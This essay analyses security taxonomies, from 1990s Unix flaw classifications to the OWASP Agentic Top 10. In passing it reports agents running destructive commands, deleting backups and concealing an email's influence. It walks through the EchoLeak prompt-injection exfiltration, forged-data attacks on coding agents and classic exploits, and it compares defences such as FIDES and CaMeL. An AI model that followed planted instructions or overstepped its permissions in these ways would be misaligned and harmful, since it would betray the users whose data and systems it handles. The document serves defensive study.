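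Taimur Aslam's 1995 thesis at Purdue University sorted Unix flaws by type into configuration errors, faults that depend on the environment, and coding errors, which had many subdivisions. Its decision procedure used a fixed series of questions to assign each flaw to a class. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, considered it more precise than the 1970s schemes, but noted in *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (1999) that it had no high-level classes for design errors.

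Another Purdue thesis, Krsul's *Software Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), classified vulnerabilities by which of the programmers' assumptions about where their software would run had failed. For instance, a programmer might assume that a file will stay the same between two steps, although another program can change it.

Krsul considered the earlier schemes ambiguous, partly because researchers used words like "fault" and "vulnerability" in conflicting ways. Krsul traced the ambiguity in one classification to branches that divided flaws by more than one principle. Similarly, a library with separate shelves for history books, French books and large books could have three places for the same book. Sorting flaws by their repair is also ambiguous. Krsul pointed out that a fault can often be corrected in more than one way, so its class isn't settled until someone has issued a particular fix.

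### One flaw, several classes

Bishop and Bailey's central requirement for a taxonomy, in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), was that it should identify each vulnerability uniquely, as biology gives each species one position in a hierarchy of kingdoms, families and genera. They wanted each flaw to have one place so that researchers could count the known flaws in a class, decide where to concentrate their efforts and look for new flaws that arise under the same conditions.

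Bishop and Bailey showed that each of two flaws could go into several classes under RISOS, Protection Analysis and Aslam's scheme. Bishop's 1999 paper works through this argument using a flaw in fingerd that the Internet worm of 1988 made famous. Fingerd is a program that answers requests for information about a computer's users.

The program fingerd sets aside memory for a name of up to 512 characters in each request, but never checks how much text arrives. Next to this memory is the return address, where the computer continues after reading the name. The attacker sends 536 characters. The first 512 contain a small program, and the last 24 overwrite the return address so that it points to that program. The computer then runs the attacker's code, which gives the attacker a command line on the machine.

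Bishop looks at this from the viewpoints of fingerd, the attacker's program and the operating system. The Protection Analysis classes come from a later presentation by Peter Neumann, who arranged them slightly differently from the four categories above.

| Viewpoint | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fingerd: it doesn't check its input | Improper validation | Incomplete parameter validation | Boundary condition error |
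| Attacker's program: it can send too much data | Improper choice of operand or operation | Violable prohibition or limit | Boundary condition error |
| Operating system: a user can overwrite the return address and run data as instructions | Improper isolation of implementation detail | Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | Environment fault |

Aslam's decision procedure helps, but it still classifies a flaw differently from the operating system's viewpoint. Bishop concluded that the procedure was well defined but did not give each flaw a unique class.

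A flaw's class can also depend on how much technical detail the analyst leaves out. If the analyst treats the return address simply as a value that changes unexpectedly, Bishop says, the RISOS class becomes asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization. RISOS mostly used that class for timing problems, but one of its own examples is very close to what happens in fingerd. In that example, a user tricks a system routine into overwriting its own return instruction.

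A flaw in xterm, a program that imitates a terminal on Unix, illustrates the effect of abstraction. The program runs with unlimited access to the machine and can record a session in a file. It checks that the user may write to the file, then opens it by name. Between these steps, an attacker can delete the file and make its name point to the system's password file. xterm then writes to the password file, which lets the attacker create an account with full powers.

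Bishop describes how the RISOS class of such a flaw depends on how generally it is described. At the level of individual system calls, it is inconsistent parameter validation, because nothing checks that both calls refer to the same file. More generally, it is asynchronous validation, because something changed between the check and the use. More generally still, it is an exploitable logic error, because the system lets someone delete an object that is in use.

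Analysts could settle many of these disagreements by always taking the viewpoint of the faulty program and describing the flaw at the level of the code. Fingerd's flaw would then be a failure to check input in all three schemes. Bishop considered recording one class for each of the three viewpoints, but objected that the classes overlap, so the right choice is often unclear even from a single viewpoint. For example, a user might give the operating system a pointer to protected memory, and the system might then change that memory. Under RISOS, this is both incomplete parameter validation and a violable limit.

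Consistent labelling may still be possible, but it needs rules about viewpoint and level of detail as well as classes that don't overlap. Bishop's argument covers the classifications someone could defend rather than the ones people choose, so we can't infer from it how often trained analysts would disagree in practice.

### Breaking a flaw into conditions

By 1999 Bishop had stopped limiting each vulnerability to one class and instead let it belong to several, each defined by a yes-or-no question. "Was this a coding fault or an environmental fault?" does not work as a question because the answer may be both. Bishop instead asked separately whether a coding fault contributed and whether an environmental fault contributed.

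The building blocks are what Bishop called primitive conditions, each of which must hold for the vulnerability to exist. The attack on fingerd needs four:

| Condition | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| fingerd doesn't check the length of its input. | The attacker's text can't reach the return address. |
| The user can alter the return address. | The program continues at the right place even if the input is too long. |
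| fingerd doesn't check that the input looks like a user name or network address. | On most Unix systems, acceptable input can't contain working instructions, so the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control. |
| The computer runs data as if it were instructions. | The jump to the attacker's code causes an error. |

Analysts can disagree about the class partly because the attack needs all four conditions, so they can reasonably call any one of them the cause. Someone thinking about fingerd will probably name the missing length check, while someone who designs operating systems may name the unprotected return address. Both are right, and fixing either problem would stop the attack.

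If two vulnerabilities depend on the same condition, removing that condition stops both attacks. Suppose another program on the same machine has the same flaw as fingerd. A length check in fingerd protects only fingerd, but preventing the computer from running data as instructions protects both programs. So whether two attacks have "the same cause" depends partly on which condition we consider.

Bishop hoped that a fairly short list of conditions would account for many vulnerabilities. Ten conditions, for example, can form 1,023 combinations, although many would be harmless. Tools could then look for the conditions, and removing them would prevent even undiscovered vulnerabilities.

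Removing a condition is not always easy. Some vendors stopped their computers from running data as code in the part of memory that holds return addresses but still allowed it elsewhere, which left the machines open to attack. The remedy may also be incomplete, because an attacker who crashes fingerd without gaining control of it has still interrupted the service.

Bishop demonstrated the method on three known attacks. Besides the four conditions for fingerd, he identified two for xterm: a gap between checking the file and opening it, and the attacker's ability to change which file the name refers to. The third attack was address spoofing, in which one computer impersonates another on a network. It works only if the attacker can predict the victim's sequence numbers, which keep messages in order, and the victim never hears from the impersonated computer.

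These examples show that the method can explain attacks that people already understand. Bishop presented the more ambitious claims as hypotheses:

- Every vulnerability has a unique smallest set of independent conditions.
- A complete list of conditions for a system is shorter than the list of its vulnerabilities.
- Each condition suggests a tool that could check for it.

The paper gives no results from tools that found unknown vulnerabilities this way, and leaves open how effective such tools would be. Bishop also noted that no general procedure can find every vulnerability in every possible system, which follows from a mathematical result called Rice's theorem.

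The problem of viewpoint remained. Bishop thought that each vulnerability might need three sets of conditions, one for each viewpoint, and said that this needed more study. In the spoofing attack, the condition from the attacker's viewpoint is that the impersonated computer stays silent, while from that computer's viewpoint it is that a flood of messages can block its connections. The hypothesis therefore requires a unique set of conditions instead of a unique class, but does not show that this is any easier to achieve.

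### What imperfect classes are good for

A classification can give each flaw one place and still not be useful. Sorting flaws alphabetically by product name would be consistent but wouldn't help anyone find or prevent them. Bishop accepted in 1999 that different groups need different schemes because they classify vulnerabilities for different purposes.

Overlapping classes do little harm when people search for flaws. Finding the same mistake under two headings wastes some of a reviewer's time, but never looking for it may leave the system open to attack. Landwehr and colleagues chose their classes for where a flaw occurs partly to suit reviewers. They sorted operating system flaws by parts such as file management and process management because programmers usually organise the code that way. The code for a single security function is often scattered across several parts.

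Classes can also help with teaching. A programmer who has learned to look for changes between a check and a later action may well notice the flaw in xterm without knowing its RISOS class. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* groups coding errors so that developers can learn to recognise them. MITRE's *Sources* lists it among the works that helped build CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, along with RISOS, Protection Analysis and the schemes of Landwehr, Aslam and Bishop. The editors evidently found the old classifications useful even though these don't meet Bishop and Bailey's standard.

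The lack of a unique place matters most when counting flaws, but forcing each flaw into one category can still be useful. One of MITRE's arrangements of CWE does this for every weakness, partly to help people track trends. MITRE acknowledges that weaknesses "defy strict categorization" but says that doing so can simplify some kinds of analysis. If everyone applies the same rule every year, a rise in one category may well be meaningful, even if the rule is somewhat arbitrary.

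Using category sizes to decide what to spend money on is riskier. Suppose an agency suffers 100 attacks like the one on fingerd. If it classifies them from the program's viewpoint, it will count 100 failures to check input and may pay for code reviews. If it classifies them from the operating system's viewpoint, it will count 100 failures to protect memory and may buy different computers. Both counts are accurate and both remedies could work, but an agency that sees only one count may never compare the remedies' costs.

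## Do the ten agent categories name ten different mechanisms?

To test whether the categories of the Agentic Top 10 are distinct, we can check at least three things: whether an incident usually falls under only one category, whether people who classify incidents independently choose the same categories, and whether each category needs its own fix. The third is the best evidence about mechanisms, because two categories that share a fix may well share a cause. But most of the data is about how many categories each incident falls under.

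### Most incidents fall under several categories

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court records. They found 602 candidates, 115 of which were duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable web page and a quotation from it that established the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

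The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources and is not an estimate of how often agents fail.

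One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked every record. Kumar and colleagues also wrote rules for matching records to the Agentic Top 10, which set the minimum evidence required for each category. For goal hijack, for instance, the source must show that an attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent. They marked 36 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI. The other 451 records received 964 category assignments, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records (78%) received more than one. The list therefore falls well short of Bishop and Bailey's standard of one category for each flaw, though OWASP never promised a strict taxonomy.

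The true overlap could be lower than 78%. The rules generally added categories to the ones a person had already chosen, and for 175 records they supplied all the categories. A broad rule can create overlap by itself. For example, the rule for rogue agents also covers agents that an attacker operates, so a record of a hacker using an agent as a tool can count as a rogue agent case.

The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often independent coders would agree. The sample also depends on who publishes. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and companies seldom report attacks that their defences stopped. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. They warn against using the category counts to judge which risks are most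 common.

Other classifications of agent failures also have overlapping categories. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) drew its categories from 185 research papers and 547 GitHub issues. Its annotators gave many incidents several labels because they involved more than one kind of failure.

### Overlap is not a common cause

An agent incident assigned to two categories may involve two separate failures, where fixing one would not fix the other. One failure may also have led to the other, or the list may have two names for the same step. The categories relabel one thing only in the last case, and an average of 2.14 categories per incident doesn't show how common that is.

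It would help to know which categories occur together. If almost every case of memory poisoning were also a goal hijack, but many goal hijacks didn't involve memory, we might treat memory poisoning as a special case of goal hijack. If each often occurred without the other, they would be harder to merge.

The 92 failures without an adversary are better evidence about causes. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had told them to publish. A perfect defence against malicious text would have prevented none of the 92. Only 38 of them involve a generative AI system that itself acted, and most of the rest involve physical machines without generative AI. But 34 of those 38 caused actual harm.

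Security tests can easily miss such failures. The InjecAgent benchmark has 1,054 cases, which pair 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the registry's 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of system in which the recorded events occurred. InjecAgent covers only three: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

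The figure of 3 out of 12 depends on a judgment call, since the researchers inferred each surface from the tool the user calls. The tests run on a generic agent framework. Even so, a company whose agent passed all 1,054 cases would have learned little about whether the agent might delete a database by mistake.

### Which categories can claim EchoLeak?

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from public reports. In outline, it has four steps:

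1. An outsider sends an email with instructions that read like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections misses them.
2. An employee later asks Copilot a question. To answer it, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions. It puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer, and doesn't mention the email.
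4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. The request passes through a trusted Microsoft service and carries the information to the attacker.

Aim Security had a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstration without actual harm.

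The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack only. Going through all ten categories with the registry's evidence rules gives a less tidy result:

| Category | Does EchoLeak fit? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Yes | In step 3, Copilot follows the email instead of just answering the employee. |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Arguably | In steps 2 and 3, Copilot uses its normal search and answer functions to leak data. |
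| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Arguably | In steps 2 and 3, the employee's access to documents serves an outsider. |
| ASI04 Supply chain | No | Nobody tampered with Copilot or with the Microsoft service in step 4. |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | No | Step 4 loads an image but doesn't run the attacker's code. |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Arguably | After step 1, the email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. |
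| ASI07 Inter-agent communication | No | There is only one agent. |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | No | The failure doesn't spread to other agents or workflows. |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust | No | Copilot hides the email's role in step 3, but no person takes the harmful action. |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Arguably | In step 3, Copilot acts deceptively and outside its intended function. |

Goal hijack is the best single label for EchoLeak, but four other categories could reasonably apply. EchoLeak fits both tool misuse and privilege abuse, even though the registry's rule for tool misuse, which requires the agent to stay within its granted privileges, appears to separate them. Copilot never exceeded its permissions, but it used permissions inherited from the employee on behalf of someone who had none.

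Small technical details can also change the category. An earlier form of the attack put an ordinary link in Copilot's answer, and the employee had to click it. That version does fit human–agent trust exploitation, because a person takes the harmful action. The email is the same in both versions, and Copilot follows its instructions in both.

Reddy and Gujral did a similar exercise with the 2023 LLM list, dividing the attack into six steps that needed five categories: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. Insecure output handling has no entry of its own in the Agentic Top 10, although the data got out without a click because an image loaded automatically. A team that used only the agentic list might concentrate on incoming instructions and never check the ways data can leave the system.

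### Five questions in one list

Some of the overlap arises because the category names answer different questions:

| Question | Categories | Answer for EchoLeak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the harmful influence enter? | Goal hijack, supply chain, memory and context poisoning, inter-agent communication | In an email |
| Which power does the agent misuse? | Tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution | Its access to the employee's documents and its ability to put images in answers |
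| How does the harm spread? | Cascading failures | It doesn't |
| Whom does the agent deceive? | Human–agent trust exploitation | The employee, who never learns that the email mattered |
| What does the agent become? | Rogue agents | A tool of the attacker, at least for one answer |

Most attacks involve a way in and a power that the attacker misuses, so we should expect about two categories per incident even if every category had sharp boundaries. The registry's average is 2.14, though this could be a coincidence given how the rules assigned categories. Even so, the 78% figure isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Landwehr and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity in the 1990s by asking separately how, when and where a flaw arose, and an incident database could do the same with these five.

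Goal hijack doesn't fit neatly under any one question. The security company Adversa AI describes prompt injection as a technique and goal hijack as an outcome. OWASP's definition includes both the technique (planted content) and the outcome (a redirected goal), so the category is easy to apply to almost any attack that works through text.

Overlap is more of a problem when two categories are answers to the same question. Tool misuse and privilege abuse both describe an agent doing harm with powers it was supposed to have. Goal hijack and context poisoning are hard to separate when the planted text sits in a mailbox, because it's unclear whether a mailbox counts as the agent's stored context. In such cases, two careful analysts may classify the same incident differently without either misreading it.

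The rogue agents category has the opposite problem, because it puts different mechanisms under one name. In its summary of the list, Aikido, another security company, gives examples that include agents that keep leaking data after a single prompt injection and cost optimisers that delete backups. The leak starts with an attacker, but an agent could delete the backups simply because someone told it to save money and didn't say what it had to keep. Filtering malicious text might prevent the leak but wouldn't save the backups.

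The number ten is also arbitrary. According to Fidelis Security, OWASP's longer taxonomy of agent threats has 17 types, and the Top 10 is the fast-access version.

### Are the categories stages of one attack?

Lakera, which also sells AI security, defends the list by saying that its risks are not independent categories but steps in a progression. It describes four phases:

- The attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, through goal hijack or memory poisoning.
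- The agent acts on this with its tools and privileges.
- The attack spreads through messages between agents and through shared components.
- Failures cascade until nobody can contain them.

TechRepublic describes a similar chain that ends with people trusting the agent too much.

Dividing an attack into phases explains well why one incident falls into several categories. EchoLeak, for example, goes through the first two phases and stops. Thinking in phases also gives security staff the useful habit of assuming that one defence has failed and asking what would stop the attack next.

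But the progression doesn't cover the whole list or all attacks. Lakera assigns no phase to unexpected code execution, human–agent trust exploitation or rogue agents. It also says every agentic breach begins with a change in what the agent believes, but postmark-mcp, a package that supplied tools to agents, is a counterexample. Help Net Security reports that its makers released 15 clean versions and then added a line of code that leaked data. With a package like that, the model can do exactly what its user wants and the data still leaks. The progression also doesn't cover failures without an adversary, because they don't begin with an attack.

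Two categories can have distinct mechanisms even when they are stages of one attack. An assistant with permission to delete client files would still be dangerous even if a company could block every malicious email, because it might misunderstand an honest request.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (2026) maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security, so a good defence against injection would help across much of the list. The six may still be distinct categories, because the mapping shows that injection can lead to each failure, not that it always does. Tool misuse, for instance, can also result from ambiguous instructions.

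The count of six also depends on how far one follows the consequences. An injected instruction might lead an agent to raise false alarms that other agents act on, or to persuade a finance worker to approve a payment. Someone who included every failure an injection could eventually cause might well reach eight, while counting only the immediate effect might give one or two.

### Do independent coders agree?

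The best evidence that people can apply an OWASP list consistently comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026). Two of its authors independently classified 100 randomly selected security advisories with the 2025 LLM list. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. AC1 is a similar measure to kappa but is less sensitive to some labels being much more common than others.

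This is far better than the 26% match that Lambros and Wilson got when they reclassified OWASP's agent incidents. One likely reason is that the two annotators had a detailed guide and looked for the main way each weakness exposed the system. Bishop's work on older software flaws suggests that such instructions matter a great deal. The annotators were also colleagues on the project, so two companies with only the list to go on would probably agree less often.

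Some categories are much harder to apply than others. When Lambros and Wilson checked their classifier's labels by hand, 93% were correct for supply chain and 93% for prompt injection, but only 31% for hidden context exposure. They think accuracy depends on how clearly a category's definition distinguishes it from similar categories. For example, the classifier often confused vector and embedding weaknesses with data and model poisoning.

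All of these tests used the LLM list's categories. It would be fairly easy to run one on the agentic list. Two teams could independently categorize the same 100 records using the registry's evidence rules, then publish how often they agreed for each category.

### Harang's repairs to the LLM list

Rich Harang (2025) went through the older list entry by entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. Harang works on LLM security and contributed to its first edition but not to the 2025 one.

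| 2025 category | Harang's view |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Keep it first. Direct and indirect injection could be separate, and the indirect kind matters more in practice. |
| Sensitive information disclosure | It mixes leaks of training data with leaks of what users type in, and some remedies address other threats. |
| Supply chain | It is very broad. An example about recovering other users' data from a graphics chip belongs under disclosure. |
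| Data and model poisoning | It isn't distinct enough from supply chain, and it leaves out the most important remedy, which is controlling who can change the training data. |
| Improper output handling | Keep it. |
| Excessive agency | Rename it "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". |
| System prompt leakage | The name is misleading. The real risk is that developers believe these instructions are secret. |
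| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The name is unclear, and the contents could go under prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. |
| Misinformation | The content is fine, but it isn't strictly a security issue. |
| Unbounded consumption | It starts with exhausted resources and high costs, then moves on to copying the model, which needs different remedies. |

Many of these complaints are about remedies listed under the wrong threat, which can do more damage than an awkward name. One remedy for disclosure was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. Harang points out that this protects users from an untrustworthy company running the model but doesn't stop someone from extracting data by asking the model questions. A team could spend a lot of money following this advice and be no safer from the threat in the heading.

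The classification data support some of the critique. System prompt leakage (now called hidden context exposure) and vector and embedding weaknesses were among the hardest categories for Lambros and Wilson's classifier. But supply chain, which Harang considers too broad, was one of the easiest, and a category can be easy to recognise even if its problems need different solutions.

The 2026 edition addressed little of this, and OWASP made none of the mergers or splits. The new name "hidden context exposure" still suggests that the exposure itself is the danger. Excessive agency kept its name, and misinformation moved up the list rather than being removed. The edition's leaders come closest to Harang's view when they advise planning for a manipulated model, though Harang had wanted OWASP to say much more forcefully that all security controls belong outside the model.

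Harang nevertheless called the list's existence "a net good", because people can learn from it about risks they may not know exist. That is a sensible view of an awareness list, and OWASP could make any of the proposed repairs without abandoning the format.

### Does each category need its own fix?

Cisco has a similar complaint about both OWASP lists. Its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says they help teams design controls but are hard to put into practice when choosing those controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had a reason to find fault.

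Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences with six elements of the EchoLeak attack, and none covers all six. They expect four of them to stop the final leak: an approved list of web addresses, strict limits on what the app may load, a controlled service for fetching images, and human approval for external content. The first three work on outgoing requests, whatever the model outputs. The comparison is theoretical, since they ran no experiments, but if it is right, the most reliable place to stop this "goal hijack" is at the outgoing requests, which have little to do with the agent's goals.

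Several agentic categories do seem to need fixes of their own:

- **Supply chain:** Companies have to check the tools and updates they install. Protecting the model from malicious text would not have removed the leaking line from postmark-mcp.
- **Inter-agent communication:** Agents need a way to verify who sent a message.
- **Unexpected code execution:** The machine needs reliable limits on what commands can do. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers change the agent's environment, so that commands on the approved list ran the attacker's code.
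- **Human–agent trust:** People need clear warnings and a way to check what the agent tells them. EchoLeak would have got past these, because it never asked the employee to approve anything.

Tool misuse and privilege abuse are much more alike. Zealynx, a security firm, says that they overlap when tools have too many privileges but that the fixes belong in different layers. For privilege abuse, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and requiring authorisation whenever an agent gains new powers. Like limiting what a tool can do, this is a way to apply least privilege, though an engineer could treat the two as separate. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls privilege abuse the agentic evolution of excessive agency, the category that Harang wanted to rename after least privilege.

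Goal hijack and memory poisoning share a defence at the point where untrusted text enters. They differ mainly in the clean-up, since planted text can survive in an agent's memory after someone deletes the original message. Cascading failures and rogue agents are outcomes with many possible causes. For rogue agents, Aikido lists governance, isolation, monitoring and a kill switch, which would also limit the damage from most other categories.

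If we merge the two close pairs and set aside the two results, the ten categories name about six mechanisms: untrusted text, compromised components, unverified messages, excessive permissions, weak limits on code and misplaced human trust. Someone who gives more weight to cleaning up an agent's memory could reasonably count seven. A bank that assigns one engineer to each category should at least have the same person handle tool misuse and privilege abuse, because both involve deciding what the agent may do.

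## Is there one failure beneath the categories?

Grouping the ten agentic categories by their fixes leaves about six mechanisms. Some security specialists think even six is too many, because most attacks on agents have the same underlying problem. They disagree about what it is, with some blaming how language models read text and others blaming how much power people give agents.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

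An agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched into one long text, and the model predicts what comes next. Nothing in this process separates instructions from material the model is only meant to read, so any content that reaches the model may steer it. On this view, goal hijack, memory poisoning and much of tool misuse are the same failure and differ only in how the content reaches the model.

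David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a well-known version of this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. David C had noticed that many people with web security experience mistook prompt injection for a problem they already knew how to fix.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting whatever name a customer types directly into an SQL query. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query so that it lists everyone's orders. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a blank for the name. The database treats whatever goes into the blank purely as a value, so if a customer types a command, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their name.

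This works because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model doesn't and so has no blank for untrusted text. Developers can put an email between markers, with a warning that everything inside is data, but the markers and the warning are only more text in the model's input. Training a model to prioritize its developer's instructions makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. Filters for suspicious phrases are weaker still, since attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should concentrate on limiting what it can do.

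Some recent benchmark results make the problem look much smaller. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tried 935 attacks with planted instructions on an agent running GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded, even without added defences. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that none of 949 attempts worked against GPT-5.5, but they warn against reading this as immunity, because benchmarks repeat known attacks. When other researchers let attackers adapt to their targets on a large scale, some attacks succeeded against every leading model they evaluated.

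Choi and colleagues also found an attack that contains no instruction. A mail tool typically gives the model a list of messages, with separate fields for the sender and the body. The attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another, with a false sender. The model processes this as two emails, the second apparently from a trusted colleague. It then does what its user asked, using the forged information.

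Ordinary software would reject a forgery with the wrong punctuation, but a language model may still accept it. Forgeries that used dollar signs instead of quotation marks still succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 39% of cases. Forged data also succeeded in 49% of 108 attacks on the agent that had resisted almost all the planted instructions. In one demonstration, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of a completed review. Three real coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, were vulnerable to this and could recommend malicious code that they had never looked at.

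These attacks would still work on a model that never obeyed a planted instruction. If there is a single weakness, it must be broader than confusing instructions with data. The model can't reliably tell where a piece of text came from, so it can't reliably judge how far to trust it.

### A deputy with two masters

The other diagnosis is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a slightly altered account of how Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost a billing file. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

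Hardy couldn't find a line of code to blame. The part that wrote debugging information had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, it acted with the user's authority and its own, and had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. Three conditions had to hold together:

- The program had authority that the user lacked.
- The user could influence what the program did with it.
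- Nothing tied each action to the authority of the person who had asked for it.

Hardy's remedy removes the third condition by using *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and this user would have had none for the billing records.

Users were supposed to supply a file name, and the compiler used it as one, so it never treated data as an instruction. A confused deputy therefore doesn't require the weakness that David C describes, although a language model can have both problems. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers can repair an ordinary deputy but can't guarantee that a model will resist manipulation.

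Agents can also confuse one another. Under identity and privilege abuse, PointGuard AI lists a pattern in which an agent with few privileges passes valid-looking instructions to one with many. Both may have genuine credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, so security teams also have to check whom an agent is acting for.

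Capabilities alone would not protect the email assistant, because its owner has properly given it the power to read and send messages. The mail server receives no indication that this reply was an outsider's idea. To provide one, the system would have to track which text influenced the decision, as the first diagnosis also requires. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formalizes part of this connection. It defines what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can affect what should be trusted.

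### Which conditions must hold together?

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers users a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He writes that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three features. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea for developers. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session, unless the agent has human supervision or another reliable check.

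| What the attack needs | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule | The email attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A way in | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs | The outsider's email |
| Something valuable | Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data | The conversation and attachments |
| A way to do harm | External communication that could carry stolen data | Changing state or communicating externally | The power to send email |

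Willison's version covers data theft. Meta's also covers attacks that trick an agent into changing records or making a payment, because "changing state" includes any lasting effect on another system.

For an email assistant, Meta suggests three ways to comply. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. Each option removes something people want from an email assistant. The conditions are also easy to meet by accident. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, and Willison notes that loading an image may be enough to get data out.

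As with Bishop's primitive conditions, people can disagree about which of these is the cause, and their answer may depend on what they can change. A company that trains models can work on how they handle untrusted text. A bank that buys a model can't, but it can decide what the agent may read and do.

Meta's rule doesn't prevent some serious failures. One of its examples of a compliant agent is an internal coding assistant that can access and change production systems but reads only trusted material. Such an agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and recommends it as a supplement to least privilege.

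### How far does one repair reach?

If many categories share a cause, a defence that removes it should help with all of them. One candidate is *information-flow control*, which labels the data an agent handles to record whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When an agent combines several documents, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both may receive it.

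Ordinary software checks the labels against a policy before the agent takes a consequential action. An integrity policy might allow the action only if everything that influenced the decision was trusted. A confidentiality policy might allow the agent to send data only to people who may read it. The model doesn't control these checks, so manipulating it can't cause them to be skipped.

Applied crudely, this makes an agent nearly useless, because reading one outside email would bar it from sending anything afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model sees placeholders in place of the emails' text. It passes these to a second, quarantined model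 that has no tools. The main model then gets back a placeholder for the summary and sends that to the colleague, so it decides to send the message without reading anything an outsider wrote. If it needs to know something about the emails, it can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, since a one-word answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

In CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the main model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task before any untrusted content arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, while a quarantined model handles the content. If the user asks for a summary of an email thread, the program fetches the thread, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. An instruction hidden in the thread can't add a step that sends an email. This is probably the closest thing agents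 have to a parameterised query, except that the placeholder for untrusted data is in the program around the model.

An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the values in it, such as the recipient's address in an email the user wanted to send. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records when the program calls a tool.

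Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used it directly, while the other two groups adapted it:

| Test | Successful attacks | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costa and colleagues: FIDES with GPT-4o | From 152 to 0 | Completed tasks fell from 75% to 59% in the office environment and from 93% to 48% in Slack |
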